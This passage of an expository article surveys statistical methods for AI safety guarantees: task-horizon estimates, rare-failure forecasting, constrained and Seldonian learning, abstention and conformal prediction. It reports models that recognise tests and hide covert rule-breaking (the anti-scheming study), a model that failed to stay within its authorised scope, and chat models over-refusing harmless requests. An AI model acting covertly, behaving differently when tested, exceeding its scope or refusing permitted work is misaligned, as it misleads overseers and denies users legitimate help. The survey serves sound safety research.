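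The interval is this wide because METR has few tasks of that length. To estimate h, it needs tasks that are long enough for the model to fail about half of them. If a model completes three of five such tasks, the exact 95% interval for its success rate runs from 15% to 95%, so METR can hardly tell whether the tasks are longer or shorter than the model's horizon. With 30 successes in 50, the interval would be 45% to 74%. Short tasks add little information, because the model completes nearly all of them whether h is 10 hours or 50. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Its late 2025 estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was similarly uncertain, at 4 hours 49 minutes with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

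A horizon also holds only for the collection of tasks used to estimate it. When METR (2026) revised its collection in January, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, and the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

Most serious uses also require a success rate far above 50%. Suppose a model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a fifth as long as its 50% horizon. According to the curve, it would then reach 99% only on tasks about 1/200 as long as the horizon, which is under five minutes for a 16-hour horizon. This figure depends heavily on the shape of the curve, and a few careless failures on short tasks could change it considerably.

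### Forecasting rare bad outputs

A bad output that never appears in 1,000 tests may still appear after release, when a model answers millions of requests. By the rule of three, 1,000 independent tests without a failure give a 95% confidence upper bound of about 0.3% on the failure rate, or about 3,000 failures per million requests.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each test by estimating the probability p that a request produces the bad output. A model can give different answers to the same request, so p can be above zero even if the model refuses nearly every time. The researchers then study how the highest values of p grow as the number of requests rises.

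They first convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. For each of the ten highest scores, they plot the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high, then fit a straight line to these ten points. Extending this line gives the highest p to expect among a larger number of requests.

As a simplified example with two points instead of ten, suppose that among 1,000 requests the highest p is 10⁻⁴ and the tenth highest is 10⁻⁶. The top 1% of requests then starts at 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1% at 10⁻⁴. On the straight line, each time the group becomes ten times rarer, the exponent is multiplied by the same factor, here 4/6. The predicted highest p is therefore 10^−2.67, or about 0.2%, among 10,000 requests, 1.7% among 100,000 and 6.5% among a million, while the highest among the original 1,000 was only 0.01%.

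Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on Claude models from 2024, using automatically written requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest p among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

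The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. An error bound with δ = 0.05 may be false at most 5% of the time, so the forecasts are too unreliable to use as bounds.

The method relies on an assumption about the tail, the rare requests with the highest scores. Extreme-value theory shows that, under fairly general conditions, the tail of a distribution approaches one of three forms. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel form, in which the plot becomes a straight line. Their data often fit this form well, but 1,000 requests may not reach far enough into the tail to show the final slope. If one request in 50,000 uses a trick that works every time, the ten highest scores in a small test will probably not reveal it.

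The researchers also assume that test requests and later requests come from the same distribution. They suggest building tests from past usage or a small trial release, but acknowledge that attackers may adapt their requests to the model. Their largest forecasts covered 500,000 requests, and they could not check predictions for billions.

### Models that recognise a test

A language model may detect signs of a test, such as an artificial scenario, and respond differently. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of situations in real use and in 10% of the tests it does not recognise, but never in a test it does recognise. If it recognises 95% of tests, it misbehaves in 0.5% of all tests. Running more tests of the same kind would measure that 0.5% more precisely, but as an estimate of misbehaviour in real use it would still be 20 times too low.

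In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, trained models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information from users. In their tests, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the models often wrote in their reasoning that the situation might be a test, and experiments showed that this awareness made covert actions less frequent. The researchers could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the models recognising tests.

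Developers who base release decisions on such tests need scenarios that a model can't distinguish from real use. For ordinary questions, they can replay requests that users have already sent. Realistic scenarios are harder to create when the model can take actions. To find out whether it would delete a company's files, testers have to simulate the company, and any unrealistic detail may reveal to the model that it is being tested.

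## Setting safety as a constraint on performance

A detector that warns pilots of vehicles or aircraft on the runway can miss an occupied runway, which may lead to a collision, or raise a false alarm on a clear one, which makes the crew abandon a good approach. Lowering the alarm threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, so developers have to decide how to rank the two errors. One overall score is not enough for this decision, because algorithms with equal scores can balance the two errors differently, as Jacobs (2018) found in simulations for a master's thesis, *Safety through Machine Learning Applications*.

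### Three ranking rules

Suppose that one runway in 1,000 is occupied and that two detectors have the following true error rates.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Occupied runways missed | 0.5% | 2% |
| False alarms on clear runways | 5% | 0.5% |
| Misses in 100,000 landings | 0.5 | 2 |
| False alarms in 100,000 landings | About 5,000 | About 500 |

A weighted sum multiplies the number of each type of error by a weight and adds the results. If a miss counts as much as 1,000 false alarms, A's total is about 5,500 and B's about 2,500, so B is better. A becomes better only if a miss counts as much as about 3,000 false alarms. Under this rule, a large enough gain in performance can offset an increase in harm, up to a point. With a weight of 1,000 per miss, a detector without false alarms would beat A even if it missed 5% of occupied runways.

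Developers can instead set a limit on the miss rate and choose the detector with the fewest false alarms among those that meet it. With a limit of 1%, only A qualifies, however few false alarms B raises, but with a limit of 3% both qualify and B is better because it raises fewer.

In a strict order, developers compare miss rates first and use false alarm rates only to break a tie. A is then better whatever the false alarm rates are. Two detectors hardly ever have exactly the same miss rate, so false alarms would almost never count. A detector that raises an alarm at every landing would rank above both A and the other detector because it misses nothing, but no aircraft could land with it.

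A limit avoids this problem by giving strict priority only to whether a detector meets the requirement. Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, give the example of a classifier that has to be fair, which doesn't serve that purpose if it breaks the fairness requirement, however accurate it is. The weakness of a limit is that small differences near it matter too much and differences below it don't matter at all. Under a 1% limit, a miss rate of 0.99% counts as no worse than 0.01%, while 1.01% is unacceptable. The limit therefore needs a justification, such as a calculation from a target for accidents.

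Ordinary training uses a weighted sum of errors, with weights that few people would choose deliberately. The overall error rate counts a miss and a false alarm equally, so a detector that never raises an alarm has an error rate of only 0.1%, compared with 0.5% for B and 5% for A. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) describes the same problem in data for predicting state-led mass killings. Only 60 of the 6,365 records precede a mass killing, so a model that never predicts one is right 99% of the time.

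### Neyman–Pearson classification

Neyman–Pearson classification limits the rate of the more serious error and minimises the rate of the other. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson developed the idea for hypothesis tests in the 1930s. If developers knew the exact distribution of images, the best rule would be to raise an alarm whenever an image is more than t times as likely to occur with an occupied runway as with a clear one, with t chosen to meet the limit. They don't know the distribution, so they use a trained model's score instead of this ratio.

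Limiting one type of error can greatly increase the other. In a simulation by Tong and colleagues, the scores of two equally common classes follow bell curves with means two standard deviations apart. The threshold with the lowest overall error misclassifies 16% of each class. Limiting the more serious error to 5% raises the other to 36%.

The limit applies to the true error, but developers can measure error only on a sample. Suppose they have kept 2,000 images of occupied runways out of training and want a miss rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence. They sort these images by score and set the alarm threshold so that only a few score below it and are missed. To find how many misses they can allow, let q be the threshold at which the true miss rate is exactly 1%. The developers break the limit only if their threshold is above q. If 12 images score below their threshold, this can happen only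 when at most 12 of the 2,000 score below q. Each image has a 1% probability of scoring below q, so the binomial probability that 12 or fewer do is 3.8%. For 13 or fewer, the probability is 6.5%, above the permitted 5%. The developers can therefore allow 12 observed misses, or 0.6% of the images.

This is the exact binomial limit again. It remains valid even though the developers used the images to choose the threshold, because q does not depend on the sample.

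If the threshold allowed 20 misses, the more obvious choice because it is 1% of 2,000, the true miss rate would exceed 1% with a probability of about 56%. Tong and colleagues set the threshold this way on each of 1,000 generated data sets, and only about half of the resulting classifiers met the limit.

The stricter threshold causes more false alarms. If the scores of occupied and clear runways follow bell curves four standard deviations apart, a miss rate of 1% means false alarms on 4.7% of clear runways, and a miss rate of 0.6% means 6.8%. More data makes this increase smaller. With 10,000 images of occupied runways, developers may allow 83 misses, and the false alarm rate falls to 5.4%. The rule of three implies that the method needs at least about 300 images to give this guarantee.

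The guarantee concerns only occupied runways, so it still holds if they become rarer or more common, provided they look the same as before. Like other test-set bounds, it requires independent images. Tong and colleagues also describe how to extend the method to several classes in order of priority, for example by limiting the error on a dangerous cancer first, then on a less dangerous one, and leaving benign tumours until last. *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) still uses the same threshold method.

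When events are rare, the method can support only weak claims. For the mass killings, Tong and colleagues suggest limiting missed killings to 20%, with 90% confidence, if analysts can accept false alarms on up to 40% of the other records. If half of the 60 cases are held out, the threshold may miss at most two of those 30.

### Seldonian algorithms

Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, extend the idea of a limit to other kinds of harm that users can measure from data. They call their algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. If a is the algorithm and D the data it receives, the requirement is

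P(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

where g is the amount of harm minus the permitted amount. For the runway detector, g could be the true miss rate minus 1%. The requirement applies to the algorithm, meaning the whole procedure for turning data into a model, so the algorithm's designer has to make sure that it holds. The user only has to define the harm and choose δ.

A typical Seldonian algorithm splits the data into two parts. It uses one part to find a candidate model that performs well and seems likely to be safe. It then uses the other part to calculate an upper limit on g that holds with probability 1 − δ. If this limit is zero or less, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise it returns "no solution found".

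The algorithm has to search for a candidate that is likely to pass the safety test. If the test uses 2,000 occupied runways, a detector with a true miss rate of 0.9% meets the limit but passes only about 9% of the time. One with a true miss rate of 0.5% passes about 79% of the time. A search that only minimised false alarms would tend to choose a detector close to the limit, which would then be likely to fail, so the algorithm also looks for a miss rate some margin below the limit. If it misjudges the margin, it may return nothing, but the guarantee still holds because the test uses separate data.

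An algorithm could meet the requirement by never returning a model, so the experiments also report how often the algorithms found a solution. Returning no model is safe only if whatever is already in use is safe.

In one experiment, Thomas and colleagues predicted the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from entrance exams. Three standard methods overestimated men's grades and underestimated women's. Two Seldonian algorithms kept the difference between the average errors for men and women within 0.05 grade points, with a probability of about 95%. They then predicted whether a student's average would be above 3.0, under five different definitions of fairness. Only the Seldonian algorithms reliably met all five, and they did so without a significant loss of accuracy. Two other methods designed for fairness each violated at least one definition.

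Another experiment adjusted the insulin that simulated diabetes patients take before meals, with the constraint that low blood sugar must not become more common than under the existing treatment. A comparison algorithm that penalized low blood sugar in a weighted sum often proposed treatments that made it more common. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it could improve the treatment with one to five months of data. By the rule of three, this result puts the failure rate below about 1.5%, but only for this simulator.

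Several of these algorithms are quasi-Seldonian, Thomas and colleagues' term for algorithms that rely on approximations such as Student's t-test. If a rare harm does not occur in the test data, the t-test, like the normal approximation, puts the upper bound on the harm's rate at zero, so the model passes however strict the safety limit is.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, applied the method to three small language models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. They used people's comparisons of pairs of replies to train one model to score helpfulness and another to score harmfulness. They then trained each language model to be helpful while keeping the average harmfulness score within a limit, and ran a safety test on held-out prompts. They report that the method produced safe models with high probability,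 and that the replies were more helpful and less harmful than those from earlier methods.

The guarantee covers the cost model's scores, which may differ from real harm. Training on comparisons determines only the differences between scores, so adding the same number to every score would fit them equally well. A limit of zero therefore corresponds to no particular amount of harm unless developers calibrate the scale separately. The limit also applies to the average score, so harmless replies can offset a very harmful one. If 99 replies score −1 and one very harmful reply scores 90, the average is −0.09, which meets the limit. A limit on the share of harmful replies would avoid this.

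*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that a Seldonian algorithm also cannot regulate a model that someone else has already trained. A developer could still run the safety test on such a model, but would have no safer version to offer if the model failed.

### Limits during training

A model is more likely to pass a safety test if its training takes the limit into account. Developers often add a penalty, so that training minimises the average loss plus a fixed multiple μ of the harm. As Chamon and Ribeiro point out, the classical bounds then cover the total but not the harm. For example, if the loss is the false alarm rate, the harm is the miss rate and μ is 10, a total of 0.2 could mean 10% false alarms and 1% misses, or no false alarms and 2% misses.

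Chamon and Ribeiro's method changes μ, called a Lagrange multiplier, as training proceeds:

μ ← max(0, μ + η × (measured harm − limit))

Here η is a step size. The developers train the network with the current μ, measure the harm, update μ and repeat. If η is 100, the limit is 1% and the detector misses 3% of occupied runways, μ rises by 2. The penalty μ grows while the harm is above the limit and shrinks once the harm is below it. Developers choose the limit and use the procedure to search for a value of μ that enforces it.

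Sometimes no weight on misses makes the weighted sum choose the same detector as the limit. Suppose that a detector C, with 1% misses and 4% false alarms, joins A and B. With a limit of 1% on misses, C is the best because it meets the limit and has fewer false alarms than A. But under a weighted sum, C beats A only if one percentage point of misses counts for less than two points of false alarms, and it beats B only if it counts for more than 3.5, so no weight makes C the best. Using A for a random two thirds of landings and B for the rest would give 1% misses and 3.5% false alarms, which is better than C. Many earlier guarantees hold only for random mixtures of this kind.

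Chamon and Ribeiro prove a result for a single, non-random model. They assume that the network can closely approximate every function in a larger family, and that the family also contains all averages of its members. This nearly removes gaps like the one at C. With probability at least 1 − δ, the trained model's harm is then at most ε above the limit, and its average loss is at most ε + ε₀ above the lowest possible within the limit. For limits on averages,

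ε₀ = (1 + sum of the multipliers) × M × ν

where ν is the largest error of the network's approximation and M is how fast the loss can change with the output. A strict limit usually needs a large multiplier, which makes ε₀ larger. It weakens the guarantee on performance but not the one on harm.

The proof also requires convex loss functions, a model that meets the limit by some margin, and training that gets close to the minimum at every step. A plain count of errors is not convex. The number of examples needed is proportional to (d + ln(1/δ))/ε², where d is the VC dimension. For a VC dimension of one million and an ε of 0.2 percentage points, this is 250 billion, multiplied by a constant that the theorem does not specify. The result has the usual weakness of advance bounds, so developers still need a test set to show that the model meets the limit.

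*Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (Chamon, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) extends the theory to non-convex loss functions and shows how enforcing limits directly on a sample can go wrong. In its example, the better of two models meets two requirements with no margin, so chance variation in the sample almost always pushes one of the two measured values over its limit. Developers would then reject this model and keep one with twice the loss, however much data they had. The example appears to contradict a theorem in the 2020 paper, which states that enforcing limits on the sample works whenever ordinary learning does. Rejecting the better model reduces performance but not safety, because the remaining model also meets both requirements.

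Chamon and Ribeiro trained a small network to predict whether people earn more than $50,000. When it was trained without constraints, switching a person's recorded gender changed about 8% of its predictions. When training limited the effect of this switch for each person separately, less than 1% of predictions on the test set changed. *Everywhere Learning* (2026) develops the theory of such limits on individual inputs.

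### Does safety have to cost performance?

In some tasks, a safety constraint unavoidably reduces accuracy. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), an early version of the paper on Seldonian algorithms, gives the example of an employer who predicts applicants' aptitude from the quality of their résumés. Aptitude averages 1 in one group and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, and résumé quality is aptitude plus random noise with the same standard deviation. The most accurate straight-line prediction is two thirds of the résumé quality. On average, it underestimates the first group's aptitude by a third of a point and overestimates the second's by the same amount. More data does not correct these errors. Only a line with a slope of 1 removes the difference between the groups' average errors, and it raises the mean squared error from 0.67 to 1.

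The best-known dispute concerns robustness to small, deliberate changes in an image. Chamon and Ribeiro trained a network that classified 93.5% of test photographs of clothing correctly. When an attacker could change each pixel by 0.04, the network got none right. Training with a limit on the loss under attack made the network more robust but somewhat less accurate on ordinary images, and it lost more accuracy when it had to withstand larger changes.

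In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a task in which a classifier must lose some accuracy to withstand small, deliberate changes to its inputs. One feature matches the correct label 95% of the time, and small changes cannot reverse it. Many other features each give a weak hint. Together, these hints allow more than 99% accuracy, but an attacker can reverse them all with tiny changes. Any classifier with 99% accuracy on this task provably gets at most 19% right under attack, while one that uses only the reliable feature gets 95% right with or without an attack.

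TRADES, a training method from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2019), lets developers choose a point on this scale. It minimises a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and the change in the network's output under attack. On CIFAR-10, raising the weight on the second term from 1 to 6 increased accuracy under attack from 49.1% to 56.6% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 88.6% to 84.9%.

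Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that real images do not force a choice between the two. They found that any two CIFAR-10 images of different classes differ by about 0.21 or more in at least one pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Attackers in the standard test may change each value by only 0.031. A classifier that gives the same answer everywhere within 0.031 of each image could therefore be both accurate and robust. The researchers blame the trade-off on training methods that do not produce such classifiers, or that produce ones which generalise poorly.

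The two results are compatible, because in the constructed task small changes can make typical examples of one class look like the other. For photographs, Yang and colleagues' argument seems right, but showing that a good classifier exists does not help anyone find it. Later progress partly supports their argument. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports about 94% ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 74% under a stronger attack than the one in the TRADES figures. Both numbers are much higher than those for TRADES, although the best ordinary networks exceed 99% ordinary accuracy. More data, larger networks and better methods can improve safety and performance together, but a team with a fixed budget and a deadline still has to choose between them.

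### Refusals by chat models

Developers of chat models face a similar choice when they decide which requests a model should refuse. Chittepu and colleagues note that models trained to put safety first may become too cautious and refuse to respond. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) measured this with 250 harmless prompts, many containing alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about stopping a computer process. Meta's Llama 2, with its standard instructions, fully refused 38% of them. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) compared models from several companies and found that those refusing a larger share of harmful requests also tended to refuse a larger share of harmless ones (rank correlation about 0.9). These models are old, so the figures are not a guide to current refusal rates.

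When harmful requests are rare, even a low rate of mistaken refusals affects many people. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and a model refuses 1% of the harmless ones, it turns away about ten harmless requests for every harmful one it receives. Some of these refusals can cause harm, for example if someone needs to know whether two medicines are dangerous together. Developers could set a second limit on how often the model refuses harmless requests. If no model they can currently build meets both limits, they have to improve the model, relax a limit or withhold the model.

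### Decisions about release

In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The decision resembles a Seldonian algorithm returning "no solution found", because in both cases a model failed a safety test and its expected usefulness did not make up for the failure.

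The main reason for holding a model back is that a company may be unable to undo the harm after a release, whereas it can still release a delayed model later. But customers lose the model's benefits in the meantime, and some may turn to a competitor's less-tested model. Outsiders can tell whether a company is applying a limit or a weighted sum only if it publishes the test and the pass mark before it sees the results. Otherwise, it could relax the pass mark for a valuable model.

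Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once included an advance commitment of this kind, a pledge to pause development if the company did not have adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. It can then weigh a lack of safeguards against the disadvantage of falling behind.

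The case for the change is that a pause by one company limits only that company's contribution to the risk. Suppose two developers each create a 1% yearly chance of a serious accident. If one pauses and the other's risk stays the same, the total falls from about 2% to 1%. If the other takes over the first one's customers, hurries and reaches 3%, the total is higher than it was before the pause. A pledge that a company would abandon under pressure also gives the public false assurance, so it may be better to state the exception openly.

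One objection to the exception is that it applies when competition is closest, which is also when companies are most tempted to cut corners. If every leading developer adopted it, none would have to pause while they were level with one another. Nobody can measure in advance how a competitor would respond to a pause, and a company that would lose revenue by pausing is not a neutral judge. The argument about competitors may be correct in a particular case, but making an exception for it removes most of the protection of a fixed limit. A limit that applied to all developers would answer the argument, but no company can impose one alone.

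## Withholding answers and falling back

Developers can make a model's answers more reliable without retraining it by having it withhold answers for some inputs. A runway detector might draw a box only when its confidence score is high and otherwise report that it has no answer. Researchers call this selective prediction and measure it by coverage, which is the share of inputs the model answers, and by the error rate among those answers. A low error rate means little without the coverage, because a detector could achieve one by answering only the easiest image in every thousand.

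### When to refuse

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the option to refuse back to Chow (1970), who worked out when a refusal is better than an answer. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, c for a refusal and zero for a correct answer. The expected penalty for answering is then the chance of error, so the model should refuse when that chance is above c. If abandoning an approach is a fiftieth as bad as following a wrong box, the detector should refuse when its chance of error is above 2%.

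The rule requires the true chance of error, which nobody knows. A network may report 99% confidence on images where it is right only 90% of the time, and it would then answer when it should refuse. The costs can be just as hard to determine. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of an autopilot that hands control back to a driver, where it is hard to assign a cost to either the handover or a mistake. Its method lets the user choose a permitted error rate instead.

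Their procedure needs a trained network, a confidence score and some labelled examples kept out of training. The score can be the network's highest output for any class. The procedure uses it only to sort the examples, so it doesn't have to be a true probability. The procedure starts with a threshold in the middle of the sorted list, counts the errors above it and calculates the exact binomial upper limit on the error rate. If the limit is below the permitted error rate, the procedure tries a lower threshold, so that the network answers more often. Otherwise it tries a higher one. Each step halves the remaining range, so 25,000 examples take 15 steps, and each step gets a fifteenth of δ.

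Geifman and El-Yaniv tested this on ImageNet, counting an answer as correct if the right class was among the network's five best guesses. They report that the network could answer almost 60% of the images with an error rate guaranteed, at 99.9% confidence, to be at most 2%. On about 25,000 further images, it answered 59.4% and got 1.89% of those wrong. An older network could answer only 53.5% under the same limit. When only the first guess counted, the share the newer network could answer fell to 26%.

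The published counts do not seem to support 99.9% confidence, however. About 14,850 of the 25,000 images used to set the threshold passed it, and the network got about 269 of them wrong. If the true error rate were 2%, this few errors would occur in about 5% of samples, but 99.9% confidence requires at most 0.1%. With δ = 0.001 split over 15 steps, the exact formula gives a limit of about 2.3%. The search also picks each threshold based on earlier results, so a cautious correction would count every threshold it could have reached, which raises the limit to about 2.5%. Both limits are still low for a network of that period, and the method remains useful even with the stricter correction.

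A poor confidence score lowers the coverage but does not invalidate the guarantee. Geifman and El-Yaniv also tried a score based on how much the output varied when they randomly switched off parts of the network. At 60% coverage on the first-guess task, the network's error rate was more than 20% with this score and 10% with the simpler one.

Developers of language models have recently adopted the same approach. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) calculates an upper confidence limit on the error rate at each threshold, then chooses the threshold that allows the most answers while keeping that limit within the target. Other developers train the model to decline. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) points out that comparing the two approaches only by accuracy on the answered questions is unfair,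 so it adjusts the threshold until both answer the same share of questions.

### Conformal prediction

A model can return several possible answers instead of refusing. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and others developed from the late 1990s, chooses a set of answers that contains the correct one with a given probability. "Coverage" here means the share of sets that contain the correct answer, not the share of inputs that the model answers.

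Suppose a network classifies a runway as clear or as occupied by a vehicle, an aircraft or an animal, and the developers want 80% coverage. They take ten labelled images from outside the training data and give each a score of 1 minus the probability that the network assigned to the correct class. A high score means that the network did badly. In order, the scores are

0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.15, 0.22, 0.34, 0.58, 0.81

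If a new image comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the eleven places among these ten. The probability that it is below the eighth score is 8/11, or 73%, which is too low. For the ninth score, the probability is 9/11, or 82%, so the developers use that score, 0.58, as the limit. In general, for n examples and a permitted miss rate of α, they use the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

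For a new image, the program returns the set of classes whose score is at most 0.58, meaning those with a probability of at least 0.42. If the network gives "clear" 0.95, the set contains only "clear". If it gives "clear" 0.50 and "vehicle" 0.44, the set contains both, and the crew should treat the runway as possibly occupied. If no class reaches 0.42, the set is empty, which developers can treat as a refusal.

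Ten examples are too few for 95% coverage, because the rule would need an eleventh score, so the program would have to return all four classes every time. That target requires at least 19 examples.

The calculation never uses the network's accuracy, so the guarantee holds for any model and any score. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) explain in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that a useless score just produces large, uninformative sets.

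The 82% is an average over all the sets of ten images the developers might have drawn. An unlucky draw gives lower coverage for as long as the system is in use. With ten examples and this rule, about one team in 20 would get a true coverage below 60%. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 examples, which keep the true coverage between about 88% and 92% for a 90% target. An error bound is a stronger guarantee because δ limits how often such unlucky results occur. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) tries to make coverage more stable with full conformal prediction, which does not set data aside for calibration but takes more computing.

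### Guarantees for individual inputs

The guarantee is also an average over inputs, so it can hide poor coverage in a subgroup, just as an overall error rate can hide a high error rate in one. Angelopoulos and Bates give an example in which the prediction sets always contain the truth for 90% of people and never for the other 10%, so coverage is exactly 90%. Calibrating each group separately prevents this for groups that the developers know in advance.

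A patient would prefer a guarantee for someone with exactly their age, history and symptoms. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain why no useful method can give one without assumptions about the data, a result they credit to Vovk and to Lei and Wasserman. Suppose a doctor wants to predict a range for how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure, and the range must be right 95% of the time for every individual patient. No earlier patient had exactly the same measurements as this one. Imagine a second population that is identical to the first, except that the blood pressure of patients with measurements extremely close to this patient's responds in a completely different way.

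If that distance is small enough, the doctor's data will almost certainly look the same whichever population they come from, so the method will return the same range. But the range has to be right for this patient in both populations, and in the second the patient's response could be any number. To be right in every such population, the method has to return ranges whose average length is infinite.

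The theorem concerns measurements that can vary continuously. The number of possible digital images is finite, but so large that the difficulty is much the same. The solution is to assume that similar inputs have similar answers, which seems reasonable for most patients and most runways, but the data cannot guarantee it.

Barber and colleagues also studied a weaker requirement, 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. A simple way to meet it is to require 99.5% coverage overall, because even if all the misses fell in one such group, its miss rate would be at most 5%. This makes the ranges very wide, and the paper proves that no method can make them much narrower if the guarantee has to hold for every such group. Narrower ranges are possible for a restricted collection of groups, such as patients within a certain distance of one another. *Conditional predictive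 inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) describes several other such compromises.

Coverage can also collapse when the population changes. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested models for chronic kidney disease on hospital records from a different source than the calibration data. Coverage was 22–25%, against a target of 90%. Two of the models narrowed the diagnosis to a single answer for at least 99% of the patients, but about three quarters of those answers were wrong. The paper recommends using conformal coverage as a warning of changed conditions, but coverage can be calculated only once the correct diagnoses are known.

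### Limiting other kinds of error

Some answers are partly right, and counting each as a hit or a miss loses information. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the method to any loss that never rises as the system becomes more cautious. If B is the largest possible loss, developers choose the least cautious setting for which

(n × average loss on the calibration examples + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

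B, the maximum loss, is added because the loss on the new example is not yet known. With 1,000 calibration examples, a maximum loss of 1 and a target of 10%, the average loss on those examples can be at most 9.91%.

Angelopoulos and colleagues applied this to software that marks polyps in pictures of the gut. The loss was the share of polyp pixels it failed to mark, with a target of 10%. They repeated the test on 1,000 random splits of the data, each with 1,000 images for calibration and 781 for testing. The average loss was 9.87%, with a standard deviation between splits of 1.14 percentage points, so if the results followed a bell curve, the loss exceeded 10% in about 45% of the splits. The guarantee permits this because it averages over the calibration data as well as the new example, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) makes explicit. Because it limits only an average,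 it would also permit software that marks nine in every ten polyps perfectly and misses the tenth completely.

The error rate among answered questions can violate the condition on the loss, because it can rise as a model becomes more cautious. If a model gets five of 100 answers wrong, and a stricter threshold withholds 50 correct answers but no wrong ones, the error rate doubles to 10%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if the condition fails, the average loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) replaces the condition with a requirement that a single example has little influence on the result.

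Researchers have used conformal methods to remove doubtful claims from language models' answers, a procedure that *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) describes. A program splits each answer into separate claims and gives each claim a confidence score. For every calibration answer, the developers record the highest confidence score of any false claim. With 99 calibration answers and a 90% target, they sort these scores in ascending order and use the 90th as the threshold. They then delete every claim that scores below the threshold from new answers. The probability that all the remaining claims in an answer are true is then at least 90%, on average over questions.

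An answer counts as a success even if the program deletes all of it, so the guarantee is informative only together with the amount of text that remains. Reliability can also be worse for some kinds of question than for others. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) uses a threshold that depends on features of the question, and reports better reliability in subgroups.

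### Handing over to a fallback

A refusal improves safety only if the fallback does better than the model would have done. The failure rate of the whole system is

coverage × error rate of the answers + (1 − coverage) × failure rate of the fallback

Suppose a model answers 60% of inputs with an error rate of 2%. If a person handles the rest and gets 5% of them wrong, the whole system fails on 3.2% of inputs. If the person gets 20% wrong, it fails on 9.2%. Developers have to measure the fallback's error rate on the inputs the model refuses, because an image that is too blurred for the network is often hard for a person too. A person who has to take over at short notice, like the driver in Geifman and El-Yaniv's example, also needs to be awake and paying attention.

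In a vehicle, the fallback can be a second, simpler controller that engineers can verify. A runtime monitor switches to this controller when the learned one might be about to cause harm. The switch has to happen while the simpler controller can still prevent the accident. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. If the monitor and brakes take half a second to react, the car covers another 10 metres first, so the monitor has to act at least 50 metres from an obstacle.

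Programmers can write this monitor as ordinary code because it only compares a distance with a limit and doesn't check whether the network is right. However, it needs a reliable distance measurement. If the distance comes from the same learned detector that missed the obstacle, the monitor will miss it too.

Other monitors try to detect when the network itself is likely to be wrong. Valentin (2022), in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, treats such checks as one of two routes to certification, the other being a design that is less prone to errors. The checks include the network's estimate of its own uncertainty and the detection of unfamiliar inputs. Valentin asks what a monitor should do with a new combination of familiar features. If the training images show snow by day and dry runways at night, a snowy runway at night is new, but the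 network may handle it well. Flagging it would cause a needless handover, while accepting it would mean relying on a combination that nobody has tested.

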